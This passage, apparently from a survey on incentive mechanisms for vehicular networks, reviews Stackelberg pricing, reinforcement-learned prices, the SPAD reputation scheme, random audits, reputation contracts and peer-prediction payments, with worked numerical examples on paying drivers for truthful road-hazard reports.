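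Stackelberg pricing thus gets vehicles to put effort into things the platform can measure, but it doesn't by itself make them tell the truth. The platform may also accurately measure the wrong thing. If it pays per unit of sharpness, it pays as much for last week's photograph of a dry bridge as for an equally sharp photograph taken today, when the bridge is icy.

A recent market for location data has this problem in an unusually clear form. AlSagabi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Framework for Private Data Sharing in Vehicular Networks*, make the buyer of the data the leader. The buyer sets the payment, how often vehicles send their positions, and the number of servers that receive them. Each vehicle sends each message to a server picked at random, so no single server sees its whole route. The servers then combine the data by a cryptographic method that keeps the raw records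 hidden from each of them. Vehicles look at the terms and decide whether to join. Their payoff is

$$\text{payment per message} \times \text{frequency} - \text{privacy loss},$$

where the privacy loss grows with the frequency and shrinks with the number of servers.

The buyer can count messages, so it can buy a given number of them. But a vehicle that sends invented positions collects the same payment and reveals nothing about its route. Under this payoff function, a driver who values privacy at all does better by lying. AlSagabi and colleagues assume that smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically, will guard against fraudulent or inaccurate data, and they leave the details to future work. Such a program can release a payment on time, but it still needs outside evidence of where the car was.

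### Learning the price from past trades

Leaving false quality aside, a platform still has to find the right price without knowing $c$. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Metaverses Meet Vehicle Road Cooperation*, give two reasons for learning the price by trial. First, backward induction needs every player's private figures, which rational players won't disclose. Second, a computed solution fits only one situation, so the platform must recompute it after even a slight change in the game.

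In the learned version, the observation is a record of recent prices and the vehicles' responses, the action is the next price, and the reward is the platform's payoff. For the vehicle with cost $c = 8$, prices of 1, 2 and 3 cents earn the platform 1.29, 1.50 and 1.32 cents, so the learner moves towards 2 cents without calculating the vehicle's cost.

This is needlessly slow if the platform has information that the learner isn't given. A platform that knows costs have the form $cq^2/2$ can calculate $c$ from one trade. For example, a vehicle that supplies 0.125 at a price of 1 must have $c = 1/0.125 = 8$. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) develops this idea for many followers whose choices affect one another. The leader observes how the group responds, estimates each follower's marginal cost (the cost of doing slightly more), and uses the estimates to set the next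 incentives. DRL is more useful where there is no believable cost formula, or where the current price affects later outcomes.

"Regret" here means the total the leader loses over all rounds by not knowing the best incentive from the start, which differs from its meaning in papers on learned auctions. With a no-regret method, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. *No-Regret Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Application to Electric Ride-Hailing* (2025) gives such a guarantee for a leader that uses electricity prices to influence fleets of electric taxis. The leader knows nothing about the fleets' costs and sees only the resulting cost to society. With high probability, it reaches an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, and its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds cuts the average loss per round to about a tenth.

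The guarantee requires the fleets to settle, reasonably quickly, into a state where none could gain much by changing its behaviour alone. It also treats the fleets' responses as honest, so it doesn't cover a vehicle that holds back quality this week to look expensive and earn a higher price next week. Changing conditions are a further limit. The 2026 framework reviews a result that no-regret learning is impossible in repeated Stackelberg games if an adversary chooses each round's conditions, though it can be possible if they vary at random.

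### A learned price for moving vehicular twins

The DRL study of vehicle pricing that is easiest to check concerns bandwidth. In *Learning-based Incentive Mechanism for Task Freshness-aware Vehicular Twin Migration*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2023) consider cars that each have a "twin", a digital copy of the vehicle and its occupants. The twin runs on a roadside unit and supports services such as navigation displays on the windscreen. As the car drives on, its twin has to move to the next roadside unit. The platform sells the bandwidth for the move, and each vehicle decides how much to buy.

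Money flows from the vehicles to the platform here, but the structure is the same as before. Vehicle $n$ gets a benefit $\alpha_n \ln(1 + 1/A_n)$ from a transfer that takes time $A_n$, where $\alpha_n$ measures how much it values speed. Write $D_n$ for the size of its twin, $e$ for the data rate per unit of bandwidth and $C$ for the platform's cost per unit. Solving the vehicle's problem first gives its demand, and the platform's best price follows:

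$$b_n = \frac{\alpha_n}{p} - \frac{D_n}{e}, \qquad p^* = \sqrt{\frac{C\,e\sum_n \alpha_n}{\sum_n D_n}}.$$

The platform doesn't know $\alpha_n$ or $D_n$, so Zhang and colleagues train a network by PPO, as Wu did for auctions:

- **Observation:** the prices and every vehicle's purchases in the last four rounds.
- **Action:** the next price, between the platform's unit cost and a ceiling of 50.
- **Reward:** 1 if the platform's payoff at least equals its best so far, and 0 otherwise.

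The formula is simple enough that we can calculate the equilibrium from the published settings and compare it with the learned results. The figures in the last column count data in hundreds of megabytes, because that unit fits the reported results.

| Quantity | Learned | From the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Price, unit cost 5 | 25 | 25.3 |
| Price, unit cost 9 | 34 | 34.0 |
| Bandwidth sold, unit cost 6 | 27.9 | 28.2 |
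| Bandwidth sold, unit cost 8 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Platform's payoff, two vehicles | 7.03 | 7.04 |
| Platform's payoff, six vehicles | 20.35 | 20.38 |

The gap is at most about 1%, even in the last row, where six vehicles would together demand more than the 50 units of bandwidth available, which raises the equilibrium price from about 31 to about 46.

This is a success for learning without private information, but on an easy problem. The simulated vehicles calculate their purchases from the demand formula, so they always give the exact best response to the current price. Total demand then has the form $X/p - Y$, and two trades are enough to find both unknowns. With the settings of the first row, the vehicles buy 42.2 units at a price of 20 and 17.2 at a price of 40, which gives $X = 1{,}000$, $Y = 7.8$ and a best price of $\sqrt{5 \times 1{,}000/7.8} = 25.3$. Training, by contrast, used 50,000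 price offers (500 runs of 100 rounds each). The network was not given the formula, but the tests include no vehicles for which the formula would fail.

The reward would also need to change for use on a real road. If one unusually busy evening sets a record payoff, even the best price on an ordinary day earns zero reward afterwards. The platform's actual payoff would be a safer reward.

### When the vehicles learn as well

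Kang and colleagues extended the design to several competing sellers. The roadside units that currently host the twins buy bandwidth from units further along the road, and each buyer and seller has its own PPO learner with a memory of past rounds. Kang and colleagues computed the equilibrium separately, using an optimisation method given everyone's private figures, to find out where the learners should end up.

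With two sellers and three buyers, the learned prices settled at 0.9 and 0.8 after about 200 iterations, and Kang and colleagues report that both the choices and the payoffs matched the computed equilibrium. Two standard multi-agent algorithms took about 600 and 1,200 iterations. The new method's final reward was only 1.5% higher than the first algorithm's and 5.3% higher than the second's, but it was 58.2% higher than when everyone chose at random.

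Zeng, Wei and Kang (2025), in *TinyMA-IEI-PPO*, study a similar market in which the vehicles are the buyers and must run their learners on modest onboard computers. During training, each learner receives a bonus for actions that strongly affect the overall state of the market, which keeps it from settling too early on a mediocre price. Their method also gradually removes neurons that contribute little. In a test with three vehicles and two roadside units, prices and purchases levelled off after about 1,000 iterations. The method's rewards stayed closest to the computed equilibrium as the numbers of vehicles and roadside units changed. Ordinary multi-agent PPO also converged quickly, but to a poorer result.

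The plots compare average rewards, which can hide what one vehicle gains by deviating, as in the learned auctions. When both sides learn at once, their strategies may also never settle, because each side faces an opponent that keeps changing.

Some studies never compute the equilibrium. *Bi-LSTM based Multi-Agent DRL with Computation-aware Pruning for Agent Twins Migration* (2025) compares the total reward of all players with that of other learning algorithms and of random play. The total reward was highest when the network had 90% of its connections left. It was 13.9% lower with 72% left, and with 33% left the network kept 68% of its original performance. These figures are useful for fitting a network into a car, but they don't measure distance from the equilibrium. The equilibrium doesn't maximise total reward, so an algorithm with a higher total may have moved further from it. In the footage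 example with $c = 1$, the equilibrium price of 1 gives the platform and the vehicle a combined 3.50 cents. A price of 1.5 gives them 3.77 cents, but the platform gets 0.35 cents less and would therefore never choose it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Based Incentive Mechanism for Mobile AIGC Service in Vehicular Edge Computing*, return to a platform that pays vehicles to lend idle processors for generating and modifying driving data. The vehicles keep private how long they will stay in the area and how much computing power they have. Li and colleagues first prove that a unique equilibrium exists when everyone shares this information, then use PPO to learn prices from past trades when they don't. They report that their method converges efficiently towards the equilibrium and outperforms existing methods in both static and changing networks. Pricing handles this kind of private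 information well because a vehicle never has to state its capacity and the platform can see whether the work came back.

### SPAD: prices for quality, reputation for truth

Wang, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Secured and Cooperative Publish/Subscribe Scheme in Autonomous Vehicular Networks*, treat low quality and false content as separate problems. Their scheme, SPAD, is for self-driving cars travelling in a fleet. A car publishes raw sensor data, such as a laser scan of the road ahead, or processed results, such as a list of recognised objects. Other cars subscribe to the topics they need. One car, the master, keeps the list of topics and connects publishers with subscribers.

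SPAD uses Stackelberg pricing against free-riding publishers, which send poor data to save effort. It uses a reputation score against malicious publishers, which send false data, such as a forged congestion warning that keeps the road clear for themselves.

#### The pricing game

The subscribers take the platform's place as leader. Let $P$ be the total that a group of subscribers pays per unit of quality, $s$ the capability of the publisher's sensor and $\varepsilon$ its cost parameter. The publisher picks a quality $q$ between 0 and 1, and its profit, apart from fixed charges and transmission costs, is

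$$Pq - \varepsilon s q^2.$$

It therefore supplies $q = P/(2\varepsilon s)$, up to the maximum of 1. This is the earlier reply $p/c$ with $c = 2\varepsilon s$. The subscribers' benefit is $KR\ln(1 + sq)$, where $R$ is the publisher's reputation and $K$ combines the number of subscribers, the popularity of the content and how much they value it. Backward induction gives the best total price,

$$P^* = \sqrt{\varepsilon^2 + KR\varepsilon s} - \varepsilon,$$

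unless this exceeds $2\varepsilon s$, the price that already buys full quality. In that case the subscribers pay $2\varepsilon s$ and no more.

A better reputation thus raises a publisher's price only until subscribers are paying for full quality. After that, $R$ drops out of the formula, and a publisher with a score of 0.9 earns no more than one with 0.7. The remaining incentive to keep a good reputation is the threat of exclusion, since subscribers don't buy from publishers with a score below 0.45.

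Wang and colleagues assume that the system supplies every car with criteria for quality, such as the resolution and contrast of an image or the accuracy of object recognition. A sharp scan containing a forged obstacle could score well on all of these.

#### The reputation score

A subscriber that doubts some content can report the publisher to the master, which obtains the publisher's raw sensor data and uses "digital forensics" to decide whether the publisher misbehaved. Each publication carries a signature and a digital fingerprint of both the raw data and the processed results, so a publisher can't swap in different data after a complaint. This works well if a car reported an obstacle that isn't in its own scan. If the scan itself is forged, detecting the forgery depends entirely on the forensics, which SPAD borrows from other work. The scheme also depends on the master being fair, although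 the master is itself a member of the fleet.

The score has two parts:

$$R = 0.05 \times \text{role} + 0.5 \times \frac{a}{a + 1.2\,b}.$$

The role is a number from 1 to 10 that depends on the type of vehicle, with police cars more trusted than private cars. The value $a$ is 1 plus credit for successful reports and for the time since the last recorded offence. The value $b$ is 1 plus a count of offences that gives older ones less weight. The factor 1.2 makes offences count for more than good behaviour. This rule is fixed, unlike the schemes in which DRL chooses the reputation changes.

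Under the published settings, a vehicle with the top role of 10 gets 0.5 for its role alone. Its score can't fall below the threshold of 0.45 however often it lies, so a compromised police car could keep selling false data indefinitely.

#### Policy hill-climbing on both sides

The formulas require the publisher's cost parameter and the subscribers' valuation, which in practice are private. SPAD therefore lets both sides learn by policy hill-climbing, an extension of Q-learning. The subscribers choose one of 17 payment levels based on the quality they last received, and the publisher chooses one of 11 quality levels based on the last payment. Each side's reward is its own payoff.

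Each side keeps two tables. The first holds an estimate $Q(z, a)$ of the long-run payoff from taking action $a$ in situation $z$. After receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in situation $z'$, the learner updates the entry:

$$Q(z,a) \leftarrow Q(z,a) + 0.7\left[r + 0.7\max_{a'} Q(z',a') - Q(z,a)\right].$$

If the old estimate was 10, the reward is 4 and the best entry for the new situation is 12, the bracket is 4 + 8.4 − 10 = 2.4, and the new estimate is 11.68. The second table holds the probability of each action. At every step, the learner raises the probability of the action with the highest estimate by 0.01 and lowers the others slightly. While these probabilities shift, the learner keeps experimenting and is harder for its opponent to predict.

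SPAD stores its estimates in tables, not a neural network, so it isn't deep learning. For one kind of data, the subscribers' table has only 11 × 17 = 187 entries, which makes it fast and easy to inspect. But adding ten levels each for traffic density, time of day and reputation would multiply the number of entries by 1,000.

To save time, the learners start from tables filled in earlier, in similar simulated situations. Wang and colleagues call this "hotbooting".

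#### What the tests measured

The simulation covered 100 road segments in San Francisco, with 10 to 120 vehicles per kilometre. In the main reputation test, 60% of the vehicles were legitimate and always truthful, 20% were malicious and sent false or harmful content, and 20% were "speculative" and chose at random between the two behaviours.

| Alternative | How it differs from SPAD | Reported comparison |
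|---|---|---|
| Bayesian trust scheme | No roles, fading of old behaviour or extra penalty for offences | SPAD delivers a larger share of true content |
| Stackelberg pricing alone | No reputation | SPAD delivers a larger share of true content |
| Fixed price of 1.2 cents | Payment doesn't respond to costs or demand | SPAD gives both sides higher payoffs |
| Two-tier Q-learning | No hotbooting or table of probabilities | About 3,000 time slots to settle, against 800; SPAD's quality and payoffs are slightly higher |
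| Greedy learning | Ignores future rewards | SPAD's quality is much higher |

With pricing alone, subscribers paid the equilibrium price and still received more false content than SPAD's subscribers did, because the price rewards quality but doesn't depend on whether the content is true. SPAD outperformed both rivals as the share of legitimate vehicles varied from 40% to 80%.

But part of SPAD's lead over the Bayesian scheme comes from the starting scores. Under the Bayesian scheme, every vehicle starts at 0.5. Under SPAD, legitimate vehicles start at 0.65 on average, speculative ones at 0.39 and malicious ones at 0.31, because Wang and colleagues gave the legitimate vehicles more trusted roles. The average attacker is therefore below the 0.45 threshold before it sends any messages. Real attackers may well drive ordinary cars, as most honest people do. A fairer test would assign roles without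 regard to honesty and measure how long the score took to separate the groups.

The 800 time slots leave out the hotbooting runs, so part of the time saved over Q-learning comes from not counting that preparation. The list of settings gives 5 preparatory experiments, but the table of running times gives 400. After that preparation, the computing load is light, at 28 milliseconds for the reputation scores and 135 milliseconds for the learned game.

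The more serious gap concerns incentives. The publishers learn to increase their own profit, which most of the auction studies did not allow, but they can choose only quality. No learner has the option of publishing something false, and the payoff function omits what a liar gains from an empty road. The malicious and speculative vehicles follow a script whatever they earn and however low their scores fall. The tests therefore show that SPAD can filter out vehicles that lie regardless of the consequences, but not whether the threat of a low score would persuade a selfish vehicle to be honest. Testing that would require letting the publishers learn when to lie.

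### Crowdsensing and platoons

Other designs differ mainly in who does the learning. In *Social-Aware Incentive Mechanism for Vehicular Crowdsensing by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), drivers collect sensor data for tasks whose prices change over time. Commuters who regularly share a road form a kind of social network, and each can benefit from what the others collect. The paper uses DRL to find a long-term sensing strategy for all the vehicles, to maximise the drivers' combined payoff. Learning therefore helps the followers respond to prices, whereas Zhang and colleagues use it to set them. The best strategy for the group may require a driver to do more than is in that driver's own interest, so a selfish driver might ignore it.

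*Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Incentive Mechanism Design for Platoon Autonomous Driving* (2022) studies vehicles driving in close formation behind a lead vehicle, which is also the leader of the game. The lead vehicle needs data about the surroundings and offers the vehicles behind it a reward for collecting them. Each follower decides whether to take part and how much effort to make, based partly on what its partners in the platoon do. The paper solves the game by backward induction when the lead vehicle has collected the others' information, and trains every vehicle as a separate learner when it hasn't. Each vehicle pursues its own payoff, unlike in the crowdsensing design. Effort is harder to observe than bandwidth, so the lead vehicle would need some measure of the data it receives before it could pay for effort.

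A purpose-built pricing algorithm can work better than learning. *A Dynamic-Pricing-Based Offloading and Resource Allocation Scheme With Data Security* (2025) sets prices for vehicles that hand computing tasks to members of a platoon. It proves that the game has a unique equilibrium and uses such an algorithm to improve the payoffs of both sides. In simulations, the algorithm substantially outperformed several alternatives, including one based on reinforcement learning. This is to be expected when the model of costs is right, because a learner has to discover by trial what the algorithm takes as given. On a real road the model may be wrong, and a simulation built on the same model can't show how much worse the algorithm would then perform.

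## Paying for true observations when the truth is hard to check

Ice that a vehicle reports may melt before anyone can measure it. Auctions, contract menus and prices don't by themselves make such reports truthful, but the platform can check a few itself and penalise the false ones, or compare each report with those from other vehicles.

### Random audits

A platform asks a driver to look at a bridge and report on it. Looking costs the driver 1 cent of effort, and a false ice warning would bring in 5 cents, perhaps through a bonus for spotting hazards. A driver who invents a warning without looking is therefore 6 cents better off than an honest one. Now let the platform audit a random share $\alpha$ of reports, for instance by sending its own car, and fine liars an amount $P$. If an audit always exposes a lie, lying fails to pay when

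$$\alpha P \ge g + e,$$

where $g$ is the gain from the lie and $e$ is the effort saved. With 10% audits, the fine must be at least 6/0.1 = 60 cents.

*Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (2026) proves a version of this result for audits that also cancel the liar's gain. The fine must then be at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times the gain. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a gain of 5 cents and no effort, the liar returns the 5 cents and pays a fine of at least 45 cents, which matches the total of 50 from the formula above. The proof assumes that an audit never misses a lie and that the platform never fines an honest report.

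Audits can also lead people to do real work instead of cheating. In an example from *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), an applicant can earn a credential honestly at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report of assets at a cost of 0.2, and loses 2 if caught. With a 5% chance of an audit, faking costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes. With a 40% chance, faking costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential.

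Lazy reports are harder to deter than the formula suggests. If one bridge in ten is icy, a driver who never looks and always reports "clear" is right nine times in ten. An audit that compares the report with the road catches this driver only when there is ice. With 10% audits, the chance of a fine is 1% per report, so the fine must be 100 cents to make 1 cent of effort worthwhile. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models a platform that can choose a different audit probability for each possible report. In the bridge example, a platform that can fine at most 60 cents would have to audit one "clear" report in six, even though saved effort is all a driver gains from a false one.

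### Limited liability and mistaken penalties

The platform may be unable to collect 60 cents. If the driver can lose only a 20-cent deposit, the platform must audit 6/20 = 30% of reports. If it can only withhold a 4-cent fee, no audit rate is high enough, because a driver who is caught every time still loses less than the 6 cents gained by lying. Economists call such a cap on losses limited liability. The platform could instead pay a 60-cent bonus to each driver who passes an audit. This gives drivers the same incentive, but it costs the platform an average of 6 cents per honest report.

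Fines also hit honest drivers by mistake. Let $m$ be the chance that an audit wrongly condemns a true report. An honest driver now expects to lose $\alpha m P$, so the condition becomes

$$\alpha(1-m)P \ge g + e.$$

If the ice has melted before 30% of the audits, the fine has to rise from 60 to about 86 cents. An honest driver who reports ice then loses 2.6 cents per report on average, so the platform must pay that much more per report to keep honest drivers in the scheme. The economics of law enforcement, surveyed in *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), likewise starts with the probability and size of a sanction and treats mistakes as an extension.

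Cheaper checks let a city audit more of the data it buys. Zhan, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *A Reliable Vertical Federated Learning Framework for Traffic State Estimation*, consider fleet companies that supply live data to a city's traffic forecasting model but might lazily send old or random data instead. The city collects a small set of drone images, trains a model of how genuine data relate to traffic on each stretch of road, and uses it to inspect what the companies send. In simulations, penalizing lazy companies raised the city's payoff by about $130 to $400 compared with a benchmark. The check should detect random data more easily than a carefully fabricated traffic jam.

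### A repeated contract that replaces some audits with reputation

The analysis so far assumes that the platform keeps to its announced audit rate. But if every vehicle is honest, each audit costs money and finds nothing. A platform that decides each time whether to audit therefore has a reason to stop, which would make lying profitable again.

Dobakhshari, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *A Reputation-Based Contract for Repeated Crowdsensing with Costly Verification*, analyse this problem for a platform that buys measurements from one sensor over two periods. Each period runs as follows:

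1. The sensor chooses how much effort to make, which determines how accurate its measurement is.
2. It tells the platform how much effort it made, truthfully or not.
3. The platform decides whether to verify the claim at a cost of $C$. Verification always reveals the true effort.
4. The platform gives the sensor a score and pays it. The score rises in proportion to effort, up to $h$ for full effort. An unverified claim counts as true, and a lie that the platform catches scores zero.

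Writing $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the scores in the two periods, the payments are

$$\text{first period: } R_1, \qquad \text{second period: } (1-\omega)R_1 + \omega R_2.$$

The smaller the weight $\omega$, the more the second payment depends on past behaviour. With $\omega = 1$, each payment depends only on the current period.

Let $K$ be the sensor's cost of full effort, $S$ the value of a full-effort measurement to the platform, and $\delta$ the weight that both sides give to the second period. The main theorem assumes that $K > \sqrt{CS}$. The platform's best choice is then $h = K/\omega$, and it verifies with probabilities

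$$p_1 = \frac{\omega}{1 + (1-\omega)\delta}, \qquad p_2 = 1.$$

With $K = 10$, $C = 2$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the condition holds if $S$ is below 50, and full effort earns a score of 20. A sensor caught lying in the first period loses 20 immediately and another 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = 9 later, a total of 29. Making no effort saves it 10, so the platform needs to verify only 10/29, or about 34%, of the time. In the second period, reputation no longer reduces the need for audits because there is no future payment left to lose. Only 0.5 × 20 = 10 depends on the new claim, so the platform must verify every time.

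The sensor still lies sometimes, because the platform will pay 2 for verification only if it has a fair chance of catching a lie. In equilibrium, the sensor lies 2/29 of the time (about 7%) in the first period and 2/10 of the time (20%) in the second. With $\omega = 1$, it lies 20% of the time in both periods.

Reducing audits this way also costs the platform more than it saves. An honest full-effort claim in the first period is worth 29 to the sensor, compared with 10 when $\omega = 1$, and in return the platform avoids about two-thirds of an audit that costs 2. The platform also gets more effort and fewer lies, but a second theorem shows that, under the same assumptions, it always earns most with $\omega = 1$. This kind of reputation is therefore useful to a platform that can't carry out many audits, but not to one that only wants to spend less.

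Dobakhshari and colleagues leave longer relationships to future work. Their verification checks the sensor's effort, for example by counting its measurements, but not the values it reports. A car that drives to the bridge, takes ten readings and invents the result would pass this check. A vehicle that can return under a new pseudonym after a lie doesn't lose the second payment, unless the platform can carry its score over to the new pseudonym.

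### Paying vehicles whose reports match

If the platform can't audit reports, it can compare the reports of two vehicles that crossed the same bridge. Peer prediction methods pay people according to how their reports compare with other people's.

Paying 1 cent whenever two reports agree does not encourage honest reports of rare events. Suppose one bridge in ten is icy, and ice is easy to miss, so a vehicle that sees it expects the next vehicle to report it with probability 0.4. The first vehicle then expects to earn 0.4 cents on average by reporting the ice and 0.6 cents by denying it. It therefore denies what it saw, even though it believes the other vehicle is honest.

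Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, correct this by paying more for a match on a rare answer. Their payment can be derived from one requirement. Let $R(r)$ be the published frequency of answer $r$ among past reports, and let $\tau(r)$ be the payment for a match on $r$. A vehicle that hasn't looked at the road matches with probability $R(r)$. If one answer paid it more on average than another, a vehicle with a poor camera, which learns only a little by looking, would choose the better-paid answer whatever it saw. All answers must therefore pay an uninformed vehicle the same amount $C$:

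$$R(r)\,\tau(r) = C, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tau(r) = \frac{C}{R(r)}.$$

With $C = 1$ cent, a match on "hazard" pays 1/0.1 = 10 cents and a match on "clear" pays 1/0.9 = 1.11 cents. The table shows a vehicle's expected earnings if the other vehicle is honest. The second row uses a 0.067 probability that the other vehicle reports a hazard, calculated from the two figures already given.

| What the vehicle sees | Expected pay for "hazard" | Expected pay for "clear" |
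|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 0.4 × 10 = 4.00 | 0.6 × 1.11 = 0.67 |
| Clear road | 0.067 × 10 = 0.67 | 0.933 × 1.11 = 1.04 |
| Nothing, because it didn't look | 0.1 × 10 = 1.00 | 0.9 × 1.11 = 1.00 |

Honesty now pays best in both cases. In general, a vehicle that observes $o$ and reports $y$ expects $C \Pr(y \mid o)/R(y)$. When the published frequencies match the vehicle's prior beliefs, this is $C$ times the factor by which the observation raised the probability of $y$. Truth is therefore best if

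$$\frac{\Pr(o \mid o)}{\Pr(o)} > \frac{\Pr(y \mid o)}{\Pr(y)} \quad \text{for every } y \ne o.$$

Here $\Pr(y \mid o)$ is the probability that another vehicle reports $y$, as judged by a vehicle that saw $o$. Faltings and colleagues call this the self-predicting condition. It requires that a vehicle's observation raise the probability of others reporting the same thing by a larger factor than it raises the probability of any other report. The vehicle doesn't have to think that most others saw what it saw. With only two possible answers, the condition holds if seeing a hazard makes hazard reports from others more likely and seeing a clear road makes clear-road reports more likely.

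The payment can also cover effort. An honest vehicle earns 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1.04 ≈ 1.33 cents on average, and one that guesses without looking earns 1 cent. If looking costs 1 cent, the platform has to triple the payments so that the difference covers that cost. It can then deduct 3 cents from each payment so that blind guessing earns nothing on average. However, an honest vehicle that finds no match will then lose 3 cents.

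### What the peer truth serum assumes

The vehicles must have the same prior beliefs, and the published frequencies must be close to those beliefs. Faltings and colleagues prove a bound that, in the bridge example, guarantees honesty if the published frequencies are within about 22% of what drivers believe.

A sudden frost could easily break this condition. Suppose drivers now believe three bridges in ten are icy, while the published figure is still one in ten. A driver who finds a dry bridge may still expect the next vehicle to report ice with probability 0.2. Reporting ice then pays 0.2 × 10 = 2 cents on average, while reporting the truth pays 0.8 × 1.11 = 0.89 cents, so the driver reports ice on a dry bridge. Faltings and colleagues call such a lie "helpful" because it moves the published frequency towards the true one, and they prove that the frequencies eventually become accurate if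 drivers know more than the published record. Accurate frequencies are enough for an opinion poll, but the next driver needs to know whether this particular bridge is icy.

Peer comparison also requires the vehicles to see the same thing. If the ice is melting, the first driver may expect only a 0.08 probability of a match. The driver then expects to earn 0.8 cents for reporting the ice and 1.02 cents for denying it. Peer comparison therefore fails for short-lived events, which are also the hardest to audit.

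Finally, the proof assumes that each participant reports only once and doesn't collude. Both assumptions can fail in traffic, because commuters cross the same bridge every day and a fleet owner controls many vehicles.

### Coordinated lies

Suppose every vehicle reports "hazard" on every bridge without looking. Each report matches and pays 10 cents, whereas honest vehicles average 1.33 cents. If one vehicle reports a clear road instead, it matches nobody and earns nothing. Always reporting "hazard" is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays far more than honest reporting. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, describe this as a main limitation of the original peer-prediction method, which often pays more in untruthful equilibria than in the truthful one.

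A small share of dishonest vehicles can upset the honest equilibrium in this example. If the platform keeps using a hazard frequency of 0.1 and 4% of vehicles always report a hazard, a vehicle that sees a clear road expects another to report a hazard slightly more than 10% of the time. It can then expect to earn slightly more by reporting a hazard than by telling the truth, so other selfish vehicles have a reason to lie too. In simulations by Faltings and colleagues based on real air-pollution measurements, however, a group had to include most of the sensors to game an adapted version of the rule.

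*Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* (Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, 2016) addresses this problem by calculating $R$ from current reports on many similar tasks instead of fixing it in advance. The payment for a match is proportional to $1/R(r) - 1$, and a mismatch costs the participant 1 unit. If every vehicle reports a hazard on every bridge, $R(\text{hazard})$ rises to 1 and a match pays nothing. In the paper's main example, with four possible answers, an honest worker expects to earn 0.5 and a worker who answers without looking expects to earn zero. If all the workers agree to merge the four answers into two, each expects to earn only 0.33.

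The repair works only if participants can't tell the tasks apart except by doing them, as Radanovic and colleagues point out. But vehicles can tell bridges apart by name or location. They could all agree to report hazards on every bridge north of the river and clear roads on every bridge south of it. If half the bridges are on each side, both answers have a frequency of 0.5, every report matches, and each one pays 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 cent. Honest vehicles would average 0.33 cents and would also have to look at the road.

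*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) casts doubt on the value of adding audits to peer comparison. For many peer-prediction methods, it compares two schemes. The first combines the method with enough audits to make the honest equilibrium better for everyone than the dishonest ones. The second uses only audits, enough to make honesty best whatever others do. The audit-only scheme never needs more audits than the combined one, and it gives the stronger guarantee. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) takes a more favourable view of peer prediction, rating each method by how much auditing it can replace. A score of 1 means the method works as well as checking every task, and 0 means it is no better than paying at random. A high-scoring method could save a platform a lot of money if each check requires an expert.

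Some payment methods keep self-interested participants honest even when others lie regardless of payment. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) scores the classifiers that participants train against one another. It proves that honesty remains the best strategy for the others when up to half the participants are malicious, if the honest participants' classifier is as accurate as possible. The less accurate that classifier is, the fewer malicious participants the method can tolerate. *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, by Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, also designs payments for crowds in which some members respond to incentives and others may collude to disrupt the system.

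### When a lie is worth more than the payment

*Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback* (Jurca and Faltings, 2006) includes the outside benefit of a lie when calculating payments. Honesty is an equilibrium only if the payment a participant expects to lose by lying is at least as large as this benefit. In the paper's example, customers rate a plumber and can gain up to 6% of the price of the job by lying. The cheapest payments that keep them honest average 7% of the price per rating, while standard formulas cost two to three times as much. If the platform doesn't know how much customers could gain, it can instead fix a budget and choose the payments that keep customers honest for the largest possible benefit. With the same 7% budget, customers stay honest if lying would gain them up to 4.7% of the price.

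On the bridge, a vehicle that sees a clear road and reports a hazard loses 1.04 − 0.67 = 0.37 cents when $C$ is 1 cent. That loss would not deter a driver who would gain 5 dollars from an empty road. To deter this driver, the platform would have to raise $C$ to 5/0.37 ≈ 13.50 dollars. Since it doesn't know who is malicious, it would have to offer everyone the same terms and pay an average of 18 dollars per honest report. Deducting a fixed 13.50 dollars from each payment would lower the average to 4.50 dollars, but the 12% of honest vehicles whose reports don't match would each lose 13.50 dollars.

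Higher payments can even help the attacker. If the driver controls two cars and the platform compares them with each other, their false warnings match and each earns 135 dollars before any deduction.

If the platform audited 10% of reports, a fine of about 50 dollars would deter the same driver, and barring mistakes, only liars would pay it. But the platform must be able to collect the fine. Waze could only close the account of the Maryland homeowner who reported fake wrecks on his street.

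### Reward and punishment schemes for vehicles

Several schemes for vehicles combine these ideas using fixed rules. *Vcash* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2019) turns the deposit into a virtual currency. A vehicle invests some of its starting capital in each event it reports. If enough other vehicles report the same event, roadside units sell the warning to drivers and the vehicle profits. Otherwise it loses its stake. Vehicles that never report also run out of currency, because they must pay for warnings. In simulations the scheme kept false events from spreading, but because matching reports count as proof, a group of vehicles could confirm one another's false reports.

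*A Fuzzy Reward and Punishment Scheme for Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (Shahariar and Phillips, 2024) uses disputes between drivers to adjust their trust scores. A tamper-proof device in each car stores the driver's score, which ranges from 0.05 to 0.9. Drivers with a score below 0.5 can send only some kinds of warning, those below 0.25 can't relay messages, and those at 0.05 are blacklisted. When one driver disputes another's warning, a roadside unit asks trusted vehicles that pass the spot soon afterwards, then rewards or punishes the two drivers. An earlier version used fixed rewards and punishments. The new one sets their size with fuzzy logic, in which several rules can each apply to some degree, based on the severity of the incident, the driver's record and the unit's confidence in its ruling. Including confidence could soften mistaken penalties.

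Shahariar and Phillips found in simulations that the fuzzy version can encourage better behavior from drivers than the fixed version can. But they assume that drivers with higher trust scores lie less often, so a scheme that raises scores will reduce lying in the simulation whether or not it makes honesty more profitable.

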